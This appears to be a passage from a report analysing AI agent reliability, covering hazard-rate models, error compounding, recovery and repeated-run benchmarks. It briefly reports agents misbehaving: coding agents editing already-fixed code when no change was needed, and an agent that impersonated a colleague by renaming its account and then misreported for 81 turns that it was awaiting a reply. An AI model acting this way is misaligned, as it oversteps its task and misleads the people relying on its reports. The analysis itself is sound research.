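Sometimes the instruction is clear but the agent lacks a fact it needs. A driverless car can't see a child behind a parked van, however many vans it has passed. The car can slow down, and an office agent can look up a missing fact or defer to a person. Deferring fails when the person knows no more than the agent or can't answer in time. Pan and colleagues would count an agent as successful when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or hands over to a human. This rewards caution,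 but an agent that handed over every task would never fail by that standard. A failure rate calculated this way is informative only alongside the share of tasks the agent completes itself.

Agents also have to recognise when not to act. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave coding agents reports of software bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Across 50 runs each, agents built on four different models edited the correct code 60% to 90% of the time. The GPT-5 agent did best, at 60%. Newer models may do better, but a rule to defer when in doubt does little to protect an agent that acts this readily.

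Chance also causes failures. A language model usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Developers can instead make the model always pick the most probable piece. Its answers are then more consistent, but it may give the same wrong answer every time.

Retrying works better, as it does for the erratic agent described earlier, but it depends on a check that catches the failures. If an agent fails 10% of attempts at random and the check accepts one in five wrong answers, even unlimited retries leave a failure rate of about 2.2%, because some wrong answers pass before the agent produces a right one. Retrying also doesn't help after an irreversible action, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

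### When every run makes the same mistake

An agent that has no way to check its answers can still run a task several times and take the majority answer. If runs fail independently 10% of the time, a vote among five runs cuts the failure rate to 0.9%. Suppose instead that the agent misreads 4% of tasks on every run and fails at random on 6.25% of attempts at the rest. Its single-run failure rate is still 10%, but a five-run vote only cuts it to 4.2%, and more runs can't bring it below 4%. If the same wrong answer comes up in 60% of runs on a task, voting makes failure more likely, because that answer wins a five-run vote 68% of the time.

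Mehta's main experiment shows how common shared errors can be. Four agents each tried to fix 50 real software bugs, with five runs per bug. GPT-5 submitted a repair on every run, and 44% of its repairs passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five repairs failed, and these bugs accounted for 68% of its failed runs. A perfect check that picked a working repair whenever there was one among the five would have raised its success rate to 62%. More runs might have solved a few of those 19 bugs, since an agent with a 10% chance on each attempt fails five times in a row 59% of the time.

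Mehta attributes these repeated failures to a fixed misreading of the bug, because the five wrong repairs resembled one another far more than repairs of different bugs did. That similarity is weak evidence, since any two repairs of the same bug are likely to change the same code. The repeated failures themselves are better evidence that more attempts would achieve little.

Telling the agent to think first didn't help much either. When Mehta had GPT-5 state its understanding of the bug before editing, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. When it had to write a failing test first, the rate was 44.0%, although the number of bugs it failed to fix in all five attempts dropped from 19 to 16.

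Using different models helps more, because some of their mistakes differ. Together, the four agents solved 42 of the 50 bugs at least once, so a perfect check that picked the correct repairs from all their runs would have reached 84%. No agent solved the other eight, perhaps because those bugs were hard or because faulty tests rejected correct repairs. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the failure rates of several agents as if their failures were independent, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A second agent that checks the first may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

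### A floor for one method and a floor for the field

A method can reach its floor while the field keeps improving. Suppose one company's agent has settled at 2 failures per thousand tasks. A rival launches an agent built differently, which starts at 5 per thousand and has a floor of 0.2. If fixes close 10% of the gap to that floor each month, the new agent overtakes the old one after about ten months. The lowest failure rate available to customers stays flat until then and falls again afterward. A customer who compared the two agents in the first few months would have kept the old one.

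The whole field would stop improving only if every available method met the same obstacle. The eight bugs that all four of Mehta's agents failed on are weak evidence of such an obstacle, because the agents all used language models and the same surrounding software. Missing information is a more plausible obstacle, since it limits every method that works from the same facts. But a new method can get more facts. A roadside camera could show the child behind the van, and a booking form that made customers select the trip to cancel would remove the ambiguity.

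## How do errors build up during a long task?

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and all *N* steps must succeed, the agent completes the task with probability *p*^*N*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task an agent can complete from its accuracy per step. Their formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects an error, so a single one ruins the task. They go on to test both assumptions. If *p* is the probability of getting a step right, the longest task that the agent completes with success rate *s* has *H* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99% accuracy per step,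 the 50% horizon, meaning the longest task the agent completes half the time, is 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is 693. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't, because a gain of less than one percentage point per step barely changes their results.

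Longer tasks can hide progress too. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step and gets 50-step tasks. Its successor is 99.9% reliable per step, and users trust it with 500-step tasks. Both fail on about 39% of their tasks, so reliability seems to have plateaued even though the failure rate per step has fallen by a factor of ten.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps *N*, once failures are rare, the task failure rate is roughly *N* times the failure rate per step. The two rates therefore fall together, so compounding alone doesn't keep the task failure rate above some minimum.

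### A half-life for agents

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so the Oxford researcher Toby Ord measured progress in minutes of human work. His paper *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning its chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the same throughout the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. This length is the agent's half-life, and it is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work would complete two days' work 25% of the time.

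The model fits one parameter for each agent and METR's own curve fits two, yet Ord judged that the model matched METR's results about as well. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR's estimates for the best agent of early 2025 put the ratio at about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

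The results of METR's human testers didn't fit the constant-hazard model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would halve every hour and a half, falling to 0.4% at twelve hours, after eight half-lives. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, the rate after four half-lives, so the mismatch is larger than he reported.

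In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. The success rate on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

where *s* sets the scale and the shape *k* sets the direction of the hazard. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

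These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that the hazard probably falls during a task, because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that the shape parameter had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout the task.

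For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard (a shape below 1) raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon but makes high reliability harder to reach on short ones. Three workers with the same horizon and shapes of 1, 0.6 and 0.37 would succeed 0.1%, 6% and 20% of the time on tasks ten times longer than the horizon. On tasks ten times shorter than the horizon, they would succeed 93%, 84% and 74% of the time.

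### How long a task can an agent complete at 99%?

The three curves agree fairly well near the 50% horizon and disagree widely at high reliability. METR's own curve is log-logistic: *S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the curves give these horizons:

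| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 3 hours | 1.3 hours | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon. A Weibull curve with shape *k* raises that fraction to the power 1/*k*. When *k* is 0.6, the fraction is about 1/1,160, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of 37 seconds.

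In this example the log-logistic horizon at 99% is about twelve times the Weibull one. Ord reports a larger gap for the curves fitted to METR's data, where the log-logistic horizon is twenty times the Weibull one. Both curves fit that data about equally well, the log-logistic slightly better, so we can't tell from the fit which is right. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible apart from the data, but he calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

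The slope matters as much as the choice of curve. Zhao's log-logistic fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and a slope of about 0.6. Extending that curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, whereas a slope of 1 would give nearly seven minutes. Estimates for a single model are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its shape parameter to be closer to the human value. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate put it near the other models.

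None of these curves implies a plateau. If an agent's horizons at every success rate keep doubling together, its failure rate on tasks of a fixed short length keeps falling. Each nine takes 3.3 doublings under a constant hazard and 5.5 under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. The shape therefore changes the wait for each nine by the same factor.

### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks?

Whether the hazard falls during a task affects how an owner should assign work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour job, and the owner splits the job into twelve one-hour runs, each with a fresh start. If the hazard is constant, the chance that all twelve succeed is still 50%. If the hazard rises during a run, with a Weibull shape parameter of 2, splitting raises the chance to 94% because each run ends before the hazard has risen far. If the hazard falls, with a shape parameter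 of 0.6, splitting lowers the chance to 15% because the agent goes through the riskiest period, the start, twelve times.

But METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths instead of following one task from beginning to end, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant in every task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 34% on nine-hour tasks. If we read these rates as the course of a single task, 27% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour and only 4.5% of the remaining attempts in the ninth. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, not because any task becomes safer as the agent works on it.

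Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay, and Zhao worked out how large the effect can be. In his model, the hazard follows the same pattern over time in every task, multiplied by a difficulty that varies from task to task but has the same distribution at every task length. A log-logistic curve with slope *β* is then compatible with any Weibull shape within tasks from *β* upward. Similarly, if a fitted Weibull curve has a shape of 0.6, the shape within tasks could be any value from 0.6 upward, so the hazard could be falling (0.6), constant (1) or rising (2). Data from more tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard (a shape of 1) and mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

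The same objection applies to the comparison with humans. A shape of 0.37 may mean that people correct their mistakes better than agents do, as Ord suggested. It may also mean that METR's testers differed widely in skill, so the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

The distinction does not affect predictions of average success. If the agent's tasks resemble METR's, the single-run curve gives the expected success rate at each task length, whatever produced the curve. The distinction matters when an owner can tell easy tasks from hard ones. In the example above, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes on easy tasks and 52 seconds on hard ones, so an owner who recognises the easy tasks can hand over much longer jobs at the same reliability.

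### What repeated runs add

Repeating the same task separates the two explanations because the difficulty is the same in both runs. The chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds with twice the accumulated hazard. If the hazard rate is constant, a task twice as long has twice the accumulated hazard. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 58% of the time, which is also the success rate for single runs of two-hour tasks.

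If the hazard rises during a task, the accumulated hazard doubles before the task length does, and if the hazard falls, the length has to more than double. In Zhao's model, the accumulated hazard doubles when the length is multiplied by 2^(1/*k*), so comparing the pass^2 curve with the single-run curve shows the shape parameter *k*, which a single curve does not determine.

Zhao applied this to the individual runs that METR published for two versions of its task suite, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. He estimated 1/*k* for each model with a 95% interval. An interval entirely above 1 would indicate a falling hazard, and one entirely below 1 a rising hazard. None of the intervals that he counts as evidence was entirely above 1 in either suite. He describes this as a failure to find a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

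For leading models, which he defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below 1:

| Runs and tasks compared | Leading models with a rising hazard, TH1.0 | Leading models with a rising hazard, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that METR timed with human testers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
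| All pairs, only tasks whose human time METR estimated | Too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

The effect looked strong for GPT-5 in TH1.0, where the estimate of 1/*k* from runs launched at different times was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, requiring two successes instead of one shortens the model's 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.2, whereas a constant hazard would halve it. For Claude Opus 4.6 in TH1.1, the estimate was 0.57, but the interval from 0.28 to 1.05 included the constant-hazard value of 1.

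Pairs of runs launched at different times matter because runs launched together may share a cause of failure, such as a faulty server. Those runs would succeed or fail together more often than independent ones, and in Zhao's calculation this agreement looks like a rising hazard. He found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but his test would usually miss a moderate amount. Separating runs by launch time also wouldn't remove the effect of a shared cause that lasts for weeks.

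The two suites share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent confirmations. In TH1.1, the result also disappears when Zhao uses only tasks whose human times METR measured, and again when he uses only tasks whose times METR estimated. This may be partly because smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals. But the typical estimate across all eligible TH1.1 models also moved towards a constant hazard, from 0.66 with all tasks to 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated ones.

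The result depends on several further assumptions that can't be checked with these data: the mix of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, METR's choice of which tasks to repeat doesn't distort that mix, and the single-run curve is log-logistic. Interpreting the result as a hazard within a task also requires that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If long tasks are harder from the start, and their difficulty for agents grows faster than the human time they take, the same numbers appear even if performance doesn't deteriorate during the run. Zhao proposes distinguishing these explanations by testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, but METR's runs don't include such tests.

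Zhao's argument against inferring a falling hazard from a single curve is much stronger than his evidence for a rising hazard. One example of a mixture that produces the same curve is enough to make the argument, and such examples are easy to construct.

### Does accuracy fall during a run?

Scoring each step is a more direct approach. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

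The researchers scored each addition against the model's previous total, so that one wrong total didn't make every later answer count as an error. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy at that turn fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

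This is the best evidence that errors can cause further errors, because the researchers varied only the errors. Larger models were no less susceptible. But models trained to reason at length before answering weren't affected by earlier mistakes, and they could also carry out far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 without such reasoning failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. Since many current agents use reasoning models, self-conditioning may explain few of their failures.

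*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a similar decline across 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks, such as updating account balances and following a hidden chain of links. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard. But in the balance task, for example, one wrong balance makes later ones wrong too. Unless the scoring corrects for these inherited errors, accuracy would fall during a run even if the chance of a new error stayed constant.

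The study is also limited as evidence about current agents because the models it tested included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and an open model with about a billion parameters, all well behind the present frontier. On the link-following task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time when the chain had two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% at eight links to 13% at 16, whereas it would have scored 76% (0.87²) if its reliability per step had stayed constant. If that drop holds up, errors per step became more frequent as the chain grew, but each success rate probably comes from about 15 runs, since all the rates in this test are multiples of one-fifteenth.

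Mittal also claims that reliability per step levels off well below 100% as models grow. The evidence is a fairly weak correlation (0.36) between reliability and the logarithm of model size, across models available at one time, so it can't show that reliability will stop improving with later models. The study's forecasts for longer tasks are also unreliable. At its average reliability of 61% per step, the formula *p*^*N* gives 2% success over eight steps, but the study's forecast is 42%.

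The largest of these experiments compares tasks rather than steps. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in total. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and about 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. It fell no further on longer tasks, where it was 52%.

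Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reliability falls faster than *p*^*N* predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. They treated tasks of half an hour to two hours as four times as long, which gave a predicted success rate of 33%, and observed 22%. But those tasks take a person at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and a factor of six gives a prediction of 19%, below the observed rate. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks. A constant failure rate per minute of human working time predicts that it would succeed on at most 17% of tasks over two hours, but it succeeded on 80%.

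This is partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight actions from an agent. As tasks got longer, the average score, counting partly completed tasks, fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document work, but from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering. The decline therefore depended more on the type of work than on length alone, and comparing tasks by human time is weak evidence of whether agents deteriorate during a run.

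Long tasks may be harder from the beginning. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before it completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Errors had little time to accumulate in these runs, although Khanal and colleagues see the increase as a sign that errors lead to more errors.

### Fewer errors or better recovery?

Agents can also correct their mistakes, which *p*^*N* leaves out. Let *e* be the chance of a serious error at each step and *r* the chance that the agent repairs it in time. Only unrepaired errors ruin the task, so the success rate over *N* steps is

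(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*N*

With a 1% chance of error per step and no repairs, an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it completes 90% of the tasks. An agent with a 0.1% chance of error per step and no repairs would also complete 90%. In this model, a tenfold cut in the share of errors left unrepaired improves reliability exactly as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate, so it is better to work on whichever is easier to achieve.

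*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents built from seven models and three kinds of surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them. Half of the 1,184 failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7. Half could no longer recover by about step 12, and half had shown some outward sign of failure by about step 16.

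The average run had about 35 steps, so these errors come early, and earlier than they would if the chance of error were the same at every step. About a third of the runs succeeded. A constant chance of error that produced that success rate over 35 steps would put the median decisive error at about step 13. Either the chance of error falls after the opening steps, or some tasks were beyond the agent from the start. Neither explanation fits an agent whose performance gradually declines during a run. Early errors do fit the other reading of the repeated METR runs, in which longer tasks are harder from the outset.

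An early error can do most of its damage because it goes unnoticed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

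They studied 95 other failed runs, from systems in which several agents work together, and found that the original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but none mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on.

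When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried or changed the plan. No response fully removed the original error, because agents tended to change their next action but keep the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

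These figures make recovery look rarer than it may be, because Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 80% of its runs and repairs three-quarters of those errors. It then fails in 20% of runs, and someone who reads only those will never see a repair that worked. A language model also did all the labelling in their study, and no second human annotator checked it. In the coding-agent study, Zhao and colleagues also labelled successful runs, which in principle avoids the selection problem. They report that some agents recover from decisive errors and finish the task.

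Current evidence favours preventing early errors, or catching them within a few steps, over improving repair late in a run. Decisive errors usually come early, and visible signs of them tend to appear after the short period in which they can be fixed. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend checking the agent's work sooner. The gains from reasoning models in the running-total experiment also support this, though such a model may catch a slip while reasoning, before it answers, and whether that counts as prevention or recovery depends only on where the tester starts scoring.

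An early check needs something to compare the work with. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read already contained the information needed for this, but the agent had overlooked it. They judged that a separate checker that read this information could have caught 74% of the failures, but they haven't rerun the agents with one.

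## Are newer agents more reliable when a test is repeated?

On one large test of office work, the newest agents repeat a success far more often than agents released less than a year earlier. A study covering two years of older models found only small gains in reliability, partly because of its scoring method. The best agents still fail often, but now mostly on tasks they fail every time.

### Two years of models on the same tasks

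Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers turned off random word selection in models that allowed it, so differences between those models' runs came from subtler causes, such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is.

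They also ran the tasks under altered conditions, with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they had a language model look for broken rules, such as a refund that was too large. From all this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
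| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and resources used across five runs | Little; outcomes still varied from run to run |
| Robustness | Success with failing tools, changed formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal success | Already near the maximum for tools and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
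| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how much harm that could do | The newest models broke rules much less often |

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks need checking. That takes discrimination, which means being more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The owner of a discriminating agent could send the tasks it is less sure about to a person and leave the rest alone. This would rarely have worked on τ-bench, where accepting only the most confident answers was no better than picking answers at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

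The high scores for coping with failing tools are weaker evidence than they look. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. At those rates, only about 2% of all calls would have returned a failure to the agent.

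Rabanser and colleagues describe an "industry-wide plateau" in the caption of their main chart. Their evidence there is that the three companies' models score alike, which suggests that no company has a large lead but doesn't show whether scores are still rising. The small gains they report in the text were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

The τ-bench results are also too imprecise to rule out useful gains. If an agent's consistency score were 1 on half of the 26 tasks and 0.2 on the other half, its average would be 0.6, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15. A real improvement of 0.1 between two models could easily go undetected.

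### A score that can miss improvement

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety reported separately. A third of the consistency score, and therefore a ninth of the overall score, measures whether an agent gets the same outcome each time. If that part rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1, the overall score would rise by less than 0.06. The rest of the consistency score measures whether the agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources on each run. This may matter to auditors and budget managers, but an agent can complete every task correctly while taking different steps each time.

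The robustness score is a ratio, so it can also stay the same while failures fall. Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks as written and 36% when they are reworded, and its successor completes 80% and 72%. Both agents score 0.9, although the failure rate on reworded tasks has dropped from 64% to 28%.

The measure of outcome consistency has a more serious problem. Its formula, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, treats reliable failure and reliable success alike. The table shows what happens to an agent that has the same success rate on every task and gradually improves:

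| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90%, its consistency score falls to zero and then returns to where it started. Real agents improve on some tasks sooner than on others, which makes the drop smaller, but any task that moves from certain failure to occasional success still lowers the score. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to consistent failure.

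With only five runs per task, the score also comes out too high for erratic agents. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because five runs often split four to one or even five to zero. At a success rate of 90%, the expected score is 0.71 instead of 0.64.

In an appendix, the researchers describe the score as adjusted for the largest variation possible at a given accuracy, but their formula divides by a fixed number, the variation of a coin toss. The adjustment they describe would give a patchy agent 1 and an erratic agent 0 at any average success rate below 100%. That would separate consistency from accuracy, but an erratic agent that improved from 90% to 99.9% would still score 0. So neither version can show how close an agent is to full reliability. Accuracy is relevant to that question, and it rose steadily on both tests.

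### Twenty attempts at the same office task

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, counted repeated successes directly. Their test, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from five kinds of business: online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, consults company policies and changes company records. Software compares the final database with the expected one, so a wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. In 30 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a stated requirement, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential rating.

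Each of 18 models ran every task 20 times. The table shows eight of them, in order of release within each family. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of each model's failed runs that came from tasks it never solved.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks never solved | Failed runs on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 44 | 77 | 28% |
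| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 70 | 222 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 4.6% | 16 | 80 | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 | 14% |

In all three families, the number of tasks solved on every run at least tripled from the oldest model listed to the newest. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), pass^20 rose fourfold while pass@1 rose by only 12 percentage points. The rise wasn't steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 on both measures.

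The published pass^20 figures are somewhat high. For most models, Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a success. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 8.7% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 45.6%, a fivefold gain. The table's figure for Claude Opus 5 already matches this stricter count, so it would be higher under the method used for most models.

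GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than GPT-5.4 on average, but the number of tasks it solves on every attempt is nearly twice as high. It fails 147 tasks on every attempt, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. Astra is therefore much closer than GPT-5.4 to the patchy agent described earlier, which always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. An owner who can find out which tasks fall into each group would do better with Astra, while someone with a single task drawn at random from this mix would do better with GPT-5.4.

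Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved are possible. Kimi K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147. This doesn't prove that the answer keys for those tasks are right, because an erratic agent with 20 attempts could match a wrong answer key by chance.

Some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency may have come from the simulated users. They were played by another language model, which worded its messages differently on each run and sometimes invented facts. In an audit of 19,390 of these messages, two other models flagged 24% of those sent to GPT-5.2 as unsupported, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked, and the audit didn't cover GPT-6 Astra. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but it probably makes the improvement since GPT-5.2 look larger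 than it was.

A user would have struggled to spot many of the failures. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of these runs, the agent changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also showed no error. Kimi K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but an owner could benefit from those successes only with a check that identifies which attempts produced the right final records.

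### Two smaller comparisons

Coding agents show a more modest gain. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 284 software tasks, which involved answering questions about a program, writing tests for it or reorganising its code. Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, pass@1 rose from 37% to 43% and pass^3 from 24% to 29%. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, pass@1 rose from 35% to 42% and pass^3 from 23% to 29%. Each pass^3 figure has a margin of error of about five points, so neither pass^3 gain is conclusive by itself.

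Accuracy and consistency both rose here, but most of the gain in repeated success came from solving more tasks. How dependably the agents repeated a success changed little. When one run by GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded, the other two also succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4. For the Claude models, this rate rose from 66% to 70%.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in fault diagnosis. For each of 90 past incidents, agents had to find the component that had caused an online service to fail. The paper distinguished what an agent could diagnose from how reproducibly it did so. It reports that a stronger model mainly improved reproducibility, while a harness that let the model investigate over several turns mainly increased what it could diagnose. Making the model reason for longer changed accuracy by a few points at most and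 took up to seven times as long.

This is limited evidence about progress over time. Bi and colleagues repeated runs three times with only two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Luna is a mid-tier model, so the comparison is mostly between a weaker and a stronger model of about the same age. It does suggest that switching to a better model can make an existing agent more consistent, even when the agent can do few new tasks as a result.

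### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ first in what they measure. Rabanser and colleagues' score rises when an agent fails consistently as well as when it succeeds consistently, and most of its weight goes to other things. Pass^k rises only with repeated success. Agents that solve more tasks on every run can therefore improve a lot on pass^k but only a little on Rabanser and colleagues' score.

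The models tested also differ. The newest ones in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released by May 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which have the highest pass^20 in Thinkingbox, came out later. Both sets of results could be right if repeatability improved slowly until the spring of 2026 and then quickly. Astra's Thinkingbox results would look very consistent on the Princeton measure too. It had the same outcome in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, which alone gives it an outcome consistency of at least about 0.75, but it failed every run on 147 of those tasks.

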